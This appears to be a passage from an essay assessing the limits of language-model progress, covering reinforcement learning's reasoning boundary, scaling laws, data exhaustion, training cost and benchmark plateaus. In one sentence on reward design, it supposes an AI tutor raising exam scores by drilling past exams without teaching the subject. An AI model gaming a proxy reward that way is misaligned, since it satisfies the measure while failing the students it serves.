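Rare solutions can disappear for the same reason. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), the losses are concentrated on problems the base model solves only occasionally. Its correct answers appear too rarely in small groups for training to reinforce them, so other answers become more probable. In a study of 3,000 problems, ordinary training lost some of these solutions, but they survived when the researchers kept the model close to its original behaviour on those problems.

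Cai and colleagues tried to expand the range of problems that models can solve. They gave each model 256 attempts at every problem to find those it rarely or never solved. A teacher then supplied worked solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what the model could solve, and ordinary reinforcement learning followed. After three rounds, pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the starting models. Reinforcement learning without a teacher had lowered it by 0.5 points.

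So it takes only a few examples to start moving the boundary that Yue and colleagues found. But those examples came from outside the model, which learned them by imitation, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could have crossed the boundary on its own.

### Whether models learn to combine skills

A model might also learn something new by combining skills it already has. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that can apply two functions separately can learn to apply one to the result of the other. They found that reinforcement learning could teach this, and their abstract reports that the ability carried over to a different task in which the model had learned only the separate skills. Training the model to predict tokens from the same data had neither effect.

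Other results are less encouraging. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of arithmetic problems, where each result feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five problems if the model had first imitated examples with two. Without those examples, it brought no improvement, although the model could solve each problem separately. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills, with each skill practiced separately. The models often solved more than 69% of problems that needed one skill, but almost always failed when a problem needed both. On problems that called for a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

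Differences in training may explain part of the disagreement. OMEGA left out all problems that needed both skills, so the models never earned a reward for combining them. Yuan's models had practised combining skills in one task before they did it in another. In *Select and Improve*, a model that had never seen a combined problem may have succeeded too rarely to learn from its attempts.

*AuXSpec* (2026) reports one of the clearest cases of a trained model keeping its advantage over the starting model when both had many attempts. Its models translate descriptions of what a program should do into conditions that a computer can check. With 256 attempts, the starting model solved 85.7% of problems and the trained model solved 96.3%. With only eight attempts, the trained model solved 88.2%. It solved 33 problems that the starting model never solved, and missed only one that the starting model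 had solved. However, the starting model had already learned from worked examples, which can make answers less varied, so the original base model might have solved some of those 33.

### Tasks with many steps

Yue and colleagues had suggested that interactive tasks might give a different result. Two later studies of such tasks reached opposite conclusions.

In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026), Oh, Zeng and colleagues compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions on three tests, including shopping on a simulated website. They gave the base models a simple prompt and software that accepted loosely formatted commands. The post-trained models did much better with one attempt, but with 128 attempts the base models overtook them in most cases. On the shopping test, post-training a model with 31 billion weights raised the share of tasks it always solved from 0% to 26%, but also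 raised the share it never solved from 12.4% to 44%.

In the main comparison, the finished models that can use extended reasoning ran without it, so the results may understate what post-training adds. The finished models had also gone through general post-training rather than practice on these particular tests, and their developers have not fully disclosed what that training involved. But Oh and colleagues report that training on a single kind of task also made extra attempts less useful.

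Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* that trained models stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew, provided that each attempt allowed enough steps. With only a few steps per attempt, the lead shrank and sometimes reversed.

They then put both models in the same situations and compared their next actions. The trained model chose the better action in only 46.8% of situations in a programming task and 42.8% in a game about crossing a frozen lake. When the researchers inserted a mistake first, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. Training had mainly taught the model to recover from errors, an ability that LeCun's argument about compounding errors leaves out.

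This helps explain how a model can gain new abilities without learning any new kind of step. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It completes the whole task about once in 70,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 13. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found that most of their trained model's individual actions were plausible under the base model, but that the base model was far less likely to produce the whole sequence.

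Model size may explain some of the conflict between the two studies. In the shopping test, Oh and colleagues' base model with 31 billion weights overtook its finished version after about three attempts, while their base model with 4 billion weights had not overtaken its finished version after 128. Zhu and colleagues compared single actions using a model with 4 billion weights.

### What it means for an answer to be in the base model already

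A language model gives almost every possible text a nonzero probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. Whether an answer is "in the base model" therefore depends on how many attempts are allowed, and a claim about 256 or 1,024 attempts is about a practical limit.

A base model can also produce answers that no human has written. If it writes a valid proof of an open conjecture once in 10,000 attempts, a checker can identify that proof, even though nobody has written it before. So a model combined with a checker can find things that people don't know, even if Yue and colleagues are right about what training does. Training then makes such successes more frequent, which can allow the model to solve harder problems in the next round.

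### The discovery claims of 2026

Open problems are a stricter test because no one has published the answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model in the autumn of 2026, on 68 unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The model solved two within a fixed budget and might have solved more with a larger one. Those two solutions refute the claim that such systems can only repeat known results, but the model is still far from solving open problems routinely.

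In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, they include a result about the Riemann zeta function and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Independent mathematicians had not verified the manuscripts at publication, and OpenAI warned that some could contain errors. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A successful check is strong evidence that a proof is valid, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim.

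The number 722 is also hard to interpret on its own, because a collection of finished manuscripts doesn't show how many attempts failed or how important the results are. Epoch chose the problems on its list in advance, so the list shows failures as well as successes. Outsiders also can't run an unreleased model to find out how much of its success came from training, from repeated attempts or from the people who selected the problems.

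Anthropic's claim is harder to assess. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company said its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then ran the headline *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* and reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the model had information that was missing from its training text. Claude may still have contributed something, but determining how much would require a record of what the researchers told it.

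These results don't show whether the models invent concepts. A proof can be new and still use only known definitions and methods, and Lean checks whether a proof is valid, not whether its ideas are original. Mathematicians would have to see whether a proof introduces an idea that is useful in later work, which takes much longer than checking the proof. Two solved Erdős problems are therefore compatible with Byrnes's view that models with fixed weights can't build whole new fields. They are also compatible with Sutton's position, because he exempts mathematics, which he compares to planning.

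### Tasks that no checker can score

Many tasks have no reliable automatic test. *SARL* (2026) calls this a bottleneck for reinforcement learning and proposes rewarding the structure of a model's reasoning instead of its answer. This reward doesn't require known answers, but well-structured reasoning can still reach a wrong one.

Human raters can judge such work, but Silver and Sutton object that relying on them usually limits a system, because it can't discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. This limit is still higher than the one for imitation, since people can often recognise a good design or explanation that they couldn't have produced.

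Silver and Sutton prefer rewards based on the measured consequences of an AI's actions. Someone who eats a cake can judge it better than an expert who only reads the recipe. A health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a tutor from exam results. They suggest a network that combines such signals to suit each user's goal and adjusts the combination when the user is dissatisfied. But these measures only approximate what people want, so a tutor could raise exam scores by drilling students on past exams without teaching the subject well.

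Some consequences also take years to appear. When Patel gave the example of founding a company, which may succeed only after ten years, Sutton replied that a system can learn to estimate its long-term chances and treat each rise in the estimate as a reward. If signing a customer raises the estimated chance of success from 2% to 3%, the increase reinforces whatever led to the sale. This works in chess, where a program can learn which positions lead to a win by playing millions of games. A system learning to build a company couldn't practice nearly as often, so its estimates would have to rely on much less evidence.

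Rewarding individual steps is similarly difficult when their exact values are unknown. In the frozen-lake game, Zhu and colleagues could calculate the exact value of each move, and rewarding good moves made the trained model more reliable when it had few steps. In a more realistic test without exact values, two methods that estimate the value of individual steps did about as well as GRPO.

Patel points out that a reward at the end of a task provides about one bit of information, even if the attempt took tens of thousands of tokens. People learn much more from what they observe along the way, and Sutton agrees that reward is only a small part of what a system should learn from. A model could also train on its observations, but Patel has heard from researchers that the simplest way to do this doesn't work well.

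Mathematicians made progress for centuries without computers to check their proofs, relying on judgement about which ideas were sound and worth pursuing. A model might acquire similar judgement from tasks whose answers a program can check, then apply it to tasks where no program can. Yuan's experiment shows that a skill can carry over from one task to another, but a program could check the answers in both, so the experiment doesn't test this possibility.

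## The practical limits of text, computing power and cost

Even if a method could reach general intelligence in theory, its developers would still need enough text, computing power and money. Whether they have enough depends on how fast the returns shrink as they add more.

### What larger models and more text buy

The best-known measurement of those returns comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, and fitted one formula to the final losses:

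$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The term with A is the loss from the model's limited size, since even a perfectly trained network with N weights falls short of the ideal predictor. The term with B is the loss from training for a limited time on a limited sample of text. E is the loss that remains when both the model and the text are unlimited. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

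The formula explains why DeepMind's model Chinchilla beat its much larger predecessor Gopher on a wide range of tests, although training both took similar amounts of computing power:

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Size term | Text term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

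Gopher had too many weights for the amount of text it was trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase the number of weights and the number of training tokens in equal proportion.

Returns also fall quickly under the formula. Ten times more text divides the text term by 10^0.28, or about 1.9. For Chinchilla, this would lower the term from 0.163 to 0.086, a reduction of 0.077. Another tenfold increase would lower it by only about 0.04.

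These constants are less certain than they look. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the coloured points in a chart and fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.82, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, so ten times as much text divides the text term by about 2.3. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the original paper added to the error by rounding β to 0.28. With the new constants, Chinchilla's text term is about 0.075, less than half the earlier value, so unlimited text would have helped Chinchilla much less than the original formula implies.

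The practical advice to increase weights and tokens together has held up better than the exact numbers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) supports this advice. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula predicts losses less accurately the larger a training run is compared with the small runs used to fit it.

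### Why the remaining loss is not a ceiling on ability

Hoffmann and colleagues describe E as the entropy of natural text, which makes it a property of what people write, though it is sometimes read as the point where language models stop improving. Suppose half of a training text records fair coin tosses and the other half gives the answers to difficult sums. No predictor can do better than one bit per toss, but a good enough calculator could predict every answer, so the minimum loss comes entirely from the tosses. A model that reached this minimum would be excellent at arithmetic, and its remaining loss would not measure its ability.

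Conversely, loss can fall while ability stays the same. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies AI, imagines a model that trains on Wikipedia and an endless supply of nursery rhymes. Its predictions would keep improving as it trained on more rhymes, but it would not become more useful.

E is also only an estimate of the entropy of text. Researchers get it by extending a curve from models that were far from the minimum, and a new analysis of the same experiments changed it from 1.69 to 1.82. If the curve changes shape outside the range they tested, the real minimum could be higher or lower.

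### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimate that people have published about 300 trillion usable tokens, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. They began with the size of Google's index, which they put at 250 billion pages with about 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At four bytes per token, this gives

$$\frac{250 \times 10^{9} \times 7{,}000}{4} \approx 4.4 \times 10^{14}\ \text{tokens}$$

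After allowing for uncertainty in each number, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that there are 510 trillion tokens of text. They then assumed that between 10% and 40% of this text is good enough to use, and that training on it several times is as useful as having up to five times as much text.

The largest training sets with published sizes held about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and the typical size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the largest sets would reach 300 trillion tokens in about three and a half years. The full forecast gives 2028 as the most likely date for reaching that size, with an 80% chance that it happens between 2026 and 2032. Developers would reach it sooner if they trained small models on unusually large amounts of text, which makes the models cheaper to run.

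In 2022, the same group predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. The forecast was wrong because carefully filtered web pages turned out to be as useful as books and scientific papers, and because repeating text in training helped more than expected. These two findings moved the predicted date by four years, and others could move it again.

Later estimates have not changed much. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, says human-written public text may run out before 2030 but training data as a whole probably won't. According to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*, the AI Index Report 2026 still cites the window from 2026 to 2032. The leading companies keep the size of their training sets secret, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them has reached the limit.

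Running out of new text would not stop progress at once. If the scaling formula still holds at 300 trillion tokens, its text term is about 0.04 with the published constants and 0.01 with the revised ones, so more text of the same kind could lower the average loss by no more than that. Even a small drop in average loss, however, can reflect gains in rare skills that matter. Developers could keep enlarging their models without adding text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would bring as much improvement as up to 100 times more computing power divided ideally between model size and text, after which the gains would level off.

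Paying people to write more text would be expensive. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Social media and private messages contain about two quadrillion more tokens, but using them would be a serious breach of privacy, and Villalobos and colleagues think they would delay the shortage of text by only about a year and a half.

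### Using the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out what repeated text is worth. If U is the number of different tokens and R the number of repeats after the first pass, the training has the same value as

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

fresh tokens, where R* is about 15 in their experiments. The formula gives these values:

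| Passes over the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 times the original |
| 4 | 3.7 times |
| 16 | 10.5 times |
| 40 | 14.9 times |
| Unlimited | 16 times |

Training on the same text four times is nearly as good as training on four times as much text. A model with 8.7 billion weights trained four times on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that adding Python code to scarce text could help as much as doubling the text, even on tests that involved no programming.

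The limit of 16 may depend on how developers train the model. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), researchers fixed the text at 200 million tokens and assumed unlimited computing power. They discouraged the networks from memorising and combined the predictions of several separately trained models, which matched their baseline with about a fifth of the text. A model one-eighth the size of the group, trained to imitate it, kept 83% of the benefit of combining the models. *q0* (2026) tries to get a similar benefit with less computing power by combining snapshots from a single training run.

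These savings require more computing power, and sometimes more time. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) improves the results further but warns that the best settings can require a prohibitive number of training steps. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the steps must run in order, however many chips are used. The experiments used at most 3 billion tokens and models with at most 1.5 billion weights, and nobody has published a test of such methods on anything close to the whole web.

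### Training on a model's own output

Models can write far more text than people can. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year at that rate, which is about three times the number of words in the largest published training sets. But training later models carelessly on this text can make them worse, a problem known as model collapse.

Suppose one human text in a thousand mentions a certain rare bird, and a model learns from 1,000 texts picked at random. The chance that none of them mentions the bird is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, a model that only copied the frequencies in its training text would never mention the bird, and neither would any later model that learned only from its output. Each generation can lose more rare facts and expressions this way, and none come back. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ilia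 Shumailov and others, in which repeated training on model output made the output increasingly uniform and unrealistic.

The loss depends on replacing human text with model output. If developers keep the original text in the training data, each new generation of models can still learn details that would otherwise disappear. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies in which mixing human and generated text, or making the generated text more varied, reduced the damage.

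Checking a model's answers helps more, because it removes wrong ones before the next model learns from them. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training of DeepSeek-R1 used tens of millions of tokens of problems supplied by people, and that the model generated trillions of tokens attempting them. The supply of human text therefore hardly limits this kind of training in mathematics and programming. There is much weaker evidence that it works in subjects where answers are hard to check, which include most of what people write about.

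Images and video could ease the shortage too, but estimates of how much differ widely. Villalobos and colleagues count one image or one second of video as about 30 tokens, which gives 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video. They don't think this is enough to prevent a shortage. According to a study reported by The Decoder, other media should triple the supply, while Epoch AI says they might increase it tenfold or more. Nobody knows how much text a second of video can replace in training, and for a skill such as legal reasoning it may replace almost none.

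### Ord's analysis of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning depends less on human text, but in October 2025 Ord argued that continuing to improve models by doing more of it would soon become too expensive.

His main evidence was a pair of graphs that OpenAI published with its reasoning model o1. One shows the model's score on the AIME mathematics competition as OpenAI increased the computing power for reinforcement learning. The other shows the score as the model used more computing power to answer. Each covers roughly a hundredfold increase:

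| What increased 100 times | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | about 33% | about 66% |
| Computing power at answer time | about 20% | about 80% |

The line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 10,000 times as much computing power, instead of 100 times. A later OpenAI graph fits this estimate. Scores rise from about 26% to 88% as training computing power grows 10,000-fold from o1's early stages to its successor, o3.

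Ord then compared this with pre-training, the stage that produces a base model. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 multiplied the computing power used in pre-training by about 100. Other researchers had estimated that getting the same improvement at answer time takes about 1,000 times more computing power. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as that, a similar step would take about a million times more computing power for reinforcement learning.

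Reinforcement learning looked cheap at first because it started small. If it costs 1% as much as pre-training, making it ten times larger raises the total training bill from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. Once it costs as much as pre-training, the same increase raises the bill from 2 to 11 times that cost. A chart from xAI suggested that its model Grok 4 had reached equal spending on the two by July 2025. Ord concluded that cheap gains from reinforcement learning were nearly over, and that developers would have to rely on longer reasoning at answer time, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

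The weakest part of this argument is the step from a few graphs to a general law. OpenAI removed the numbers from the computing-power axes of the o1 graphs, so Ord had to infer their scale. All the training curves he had came from one company and one kind of mathematics test. His comparisons of o1, o3 and GPT-5 on other tests fit the pattern, but they rely on guesses about how much reinforcement learning each model received.

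The difference also appears when results are measured in odds, so it isn't an artefact of percentages having to flatten out as they approach 100. Reinforcement learning improved the model's odds from about 1:2 to about 2:1, a fourfold increase. Computing power at answer time improved them from 1:4 to 4:1, a sixteenfold increase, or twice as many doublings.

A better objection is that the slope depends on how developers train. The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, so choosing better problems could produce more improvement from the same computing power. Some of the gain at answer time also comes from training. Ord himself says that reinforcement learning taught models to make good use of chains of thought about 30 times longer.

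His claim that pre-training had stalled is also disputed. He based it partly on 2024 reports of disappointing returns from larger models. A commenter on his essay replied that GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's computing power, had scored ten times as high on a test of programming tasks. Ord answered that progress on one test was less than earlier steps had brought. He gives good reason to doubt that the early pace of reinforcement learning could continue at the same price, but he reached his figure of a million by multiplying several rough estimates, each of which could be far off.

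### Spending, chips and electricity

Epoch AI expects the computing power used to train the largest models to keep growing four- to fivefold a year and to reach about 1,000 times the 2025 level by 2030. A group of chips large enough for such a training run would cost around 200 billion dollars. If weights and text grow in the ideal proportions, a thousandfold increase in computing power requires about 32 times as many weights and 32 times as much text. Starting from 15 trillion tokens, that would be 480 trillion, more than the central estimate of all usable text.

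Companies have so far kept investing. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about 725 billion dollars that year, 77% more than the year before, although not all of this goes to AI. Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near 70 billion dollars in September 2026, up from just over 20 billion in 2025. If that is right, OpenAI's revenue grew faster than the threefold yearly growth that Epoch AI considers enough to justify the investment.

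Electricity may be harder to increase than spending. The largest training runs of 2025 used more than 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI projects that the largest runs will use about 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than nearly any power plant produces. In Epoch's ranking, the largest AI data centre operating by September 2026, Colossus 2, had a capacity of about 946 megawatts. The study reported by The Decoder projects that by 2030 a single site will have 1 to 5 gigawatts available, and a training run spread over several sites will have 2 to 45 gigawatts. Developers may therefore have to split training between distant data centres, which some already do.

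The same study estimates that factories could make enough chips by 2030 for a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ operations. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that the whole stock of text is enough for 5 × 10²⁸ operations, with text and model size in the ideal proportions. On these figures, text would run short at about one-eighteenth of the computing power that the chips allow.

### Price per token and price per completed task

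Training a model to a given level of ability gets cheaper each year. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that better training methods reduce the computing power needed about 2.5-fold a year, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 6. Chips also deliver about 1.3 times as much computing per dollar each year. Together, these improvements make training about 3.3 times cheaper each year, or 35 times cheaper after three years.

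What users pay is more contentious. People who think AI is becoming cheap usually cite the price per token. In 2024 GPT-4o cost about a quarter as much as GPT-4 and was at least roughly as capable. People who think it is becoming expensive look at what a finished job costs, which also depends on how many tokens the model uses and how often it succeeds:

$$\text{cost per completed task} = \frac{\text{price per token} \times \text{tokens per attempt}}{\text{success rate}}$$

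Suppose an older model costs 10 dollars per million tokens, uses 2,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time, so each success costs 10 cents on average. A newer model costs 2 dollars per million tokens, but uses 60,000 tokens per attempt because it reasons for longer. It succeeds 80% of the time, so each success costs 15 cents on average. The cost of a completed task has risen by half even though the price per token has fallen by 80%.

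A newer model that costs more may still be the better buy, because people spend less time checking and correcting its work. It may also do tasks that the older one never completes at any price. For a fixed task, though, users can often switch to a smaller model or a shorter chain of thought, which lowers the cost. Much of the disagreement about cost comes from comparing the falling price of older abilities with the rising price of the best current ones.

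### Walls, rising prices and shortages

Airliners stopped getting faster in the 1970s because airlines preferred to save fuel, even though military jets fly much faster. AI companies could similarly decide that the next improvement isn't worth its price. If each improvement cost ten times as much as the one before, and the first cost 1 billion dollars, the fourth would cost 1 trillion.

| Limit | Kind of limit | How it could stop progress |
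|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable part of text | A wall for prediction loss, but not for ability | It could not do so by itself |
| Public human text | Close to a wall, since the stock grows by at most about 10% a year | Abilities that depend on new text stop improving if no substitute works |
| Repeated text | A rising price in computing power and time | The best training runs take too long to finish |
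| Generated text | A shortage of reliable ways to check it | Models improve in mathematics and programming but little elsewhere |
| Reinforcement learning | A rising price, if Ord's slope holds | Each further gain costs more than anyone will pay |
| Chips and electricity | A temporary shortage, as long as investment continues | Investors lose confidence before the factories and power plants are ready |
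| Long chains of thought | A price that users pay again for every task | The answer costs more than it is worth, or more than a person would charge |

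## What a plateau in benchmarks or research would show

A plateau is a period in which a measure of progress stops rising, or rises much more slowly, despite continued effort. Most such measures are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models. A benchmark can level off for reasons unrelated to how good the models could become, although sceptics sometimes treat a plateau as a sign that language models have reached a limit.

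| What happens | Likely reason | What it could point to |
|---|---|---|
| Scores reach the top of a test | Models solve nearly every task | Neither kind of limit |
| Scores stop short of the top | The test marks right answers as wrong | Neither kind of limit |
| A measure becomes unreliable at high levels | It has run out of hard tasks | Neither kind of limit |
| Scores stay well below the human level despite more resources | The method lacks something, or further gains cost too much | A practical limit, and possibly a theoretical one |
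| A research field stops finding improvements | The remaining ideas are too hard to find, or the method has no more to give | A practical limit, and a theoretical one only if someone can explain why |

### Tests that stop measuring

ARC-AGI-2, a successor to Chollet's original ARC puzzles, shows how quickly models can approach a test's maximum score. Leading models scored 3.0% in May 2025. A table OpenAI published in September 2026 gives a score of 95.0%, so later models can gain at most five points, however much they improve.

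Gains usually shrink well before scores reach the top. Suppose a model of ability C solves a task of difficulty D with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(C-D)}}$$

If ability C starts equal to difficulty D and rises by 1 each year, the score goes from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The yearly gain falls from 23 points to 3, although ability grows at a constant rate. The curve is just as flat at the bottom, so progress is also hard to see on a test that is far too hard. When C rises from 5 below D to 4 below it, the score rises only from 0.7% to 1.8%.

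Faulty questions can make scores level off below 100%. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that reject correct solutions. A flawless programmer could therefore score as low as 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which can raise scores. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its collection of difficult mathematics problems, and released a corrected version in June 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the corrected version. In July 2025 the best score on the original problems in that tier was about 5%.

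A measure can also run out of hard tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's set has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of them and had estimated the times for the rest. In May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

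METR has since added much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. If that is right, the earlier ceiling reflected the limits of the test.

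Epoch's Capabilities Index avoids part of this problem by putting results from many tests on one scale. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By a common rule of thumb, five points correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months. That roughly matches METR's figures, and neither measure had levelled off by November 2026.

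### How far a plateau should move belief

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a plateau should count. The numbers in this example are only illustrative. Let T be the claim that a theoretical limit exists, and suppose someone thinks it as likely as not. After observing a plateau, that person should believe T with probability

$$P(T \mid \text{plateau}) = \frac{P(\text{plateau} \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(\text{plateau} \mid T)\,P(T) + P(\text{plateau} \mid \text{not } T)\,P(\text{not } T)}$$

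Tests often level off whether or not there is a limit. If the plateau had a probability of 0.6 with a limit and 0.4 without one, belief in T rises from 50% to only 60%:

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5} = 0.60$$

If the probability of a plateau without a limit was only 0.1, seeing one raises belief in a limit to 86%, because a plateau is then 6 times as likely with a limit as without one. In the weaker case, it is 1.5 times as likely. A score at the top of a test may even be evidence against a limit, since a limit makes such a score less likely.

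In the stronger case, an observer's belief in T should also fall from 50% to 31% if no plateau appears, because anyone who treats a plateau as strong evidence for T must, to be consistent, treat its absence as some evidence against T.

Two plateaus of the stronger kind would raise belief to 97% if they were independent. But two benchmarks made of similar puzzles may level off for the same reason, in which case the second adds little evidence.

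A plateau is also much better evidence that some limit is near than evidence of which kind it is. Suppose someone thinks a theoretical limit, a purely practical limit and no nearby limit are equally likely, and that the chance of a plateau is 60% under each of the first two and 10% under the third. After seeing a plateau, they should put the chances of the three at 46%, 46% and 8%. They can nearly rule out there being no nearby limit, but they are no closer to knowing whether the limit is theoretical or purely practical.

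### The disappointing training runs of 2024

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that Google and Anthropic were also getting less from their new models than they had hoped. Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and announced within two months that it would withdraw the expensive model from its API.

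By then the companies had found another way to improve their systems. Two months before the reports appeared, OpenAI had previewed o1, which learned through reinforcement learning to use long chains of thought. It announced a successor, o3, in December 2024. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC tests, reported that scores on the original puzzles had risen from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, despite an enormous increase in scale. It then reported a score of 75.7% for o3, which OpenAI had trained partly on the public practice puzzles and allowed to use a great deal of computing power for each answer.

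Until o3, scores on the original ARC benchmark were a good example of the fourth kind of plateau. They stayed far below the human level for four years while developers added resources. They revealed a weakness in models that were scaled up in the usual way and answered at once. The conclusion that bigger base models would not be enough has held up well, but the broader conclusion that progress in language models as a whole had stalled was wrong almost immediately.

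Opinion kept shifting in 2025. Wiblin (2026) recounts that o1 and o3 convinced many people early in the year that transformative AI was close, but by the second half of the year forecasts were for a later date than before those models appeared. The measured trends changed far less than opinion over this period.

### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, places a model in unfamiliar games that people can solve without instructions. Among leading models, the best score at release was 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Someone who looked only at the March scores could have wrongly concluded that models had reached a limit.

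ARC Prize published a second score for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The 62.7% came from its Standard harness, the software that connects every company's model to the games in the same way. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context.

The standard harness is better for comparing models, and ARC Prize treats its result as the like-for-like score. The other result is better evidence of what a complete system can do, and a claim of a limit has to cover complete systems. If OpenAI had not built those features, the 62.7% score might have looked like a gap in the model's ability to learn new games, even though better handling of its notes and history was enough to close that gap. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence, and success in small games doesn't show that it could spend months mastering a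 profession.

### Ruthenis's predictions after twenty months

In March 2025 Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, predicted in *A Bear Case* that language models would become useful tools but would not lead to AGI. He gave reasons for each prediction and dates for some, so readers can check how he has done.

Ruthenis expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4.5 by even less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4, and the pattern to continue through GPT-6. He reasoned that scaling laws describe how well models predict text, while usefulness was improving more and more slowly. The reaction to GPT-5 partly supported him. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* called the model "uneventful". GPT-6 Astra fits the prediction much less well, since it is 17 points above GPT-5 on Epoch's index and did well on games made to be unfamiliar. But the prediction is hard to refute with benchmarks,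 because Ruthenis was thinking of models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times more computing power and had said in advance that there would be "meaningless benchmark jumps".

He mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025, because he thought the benchmark was not very difficult. This was too optimistic. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had solved 40.3% of the problems in its first three tiers, and Epoch did not declare the hardest tier saturated until September 2026.

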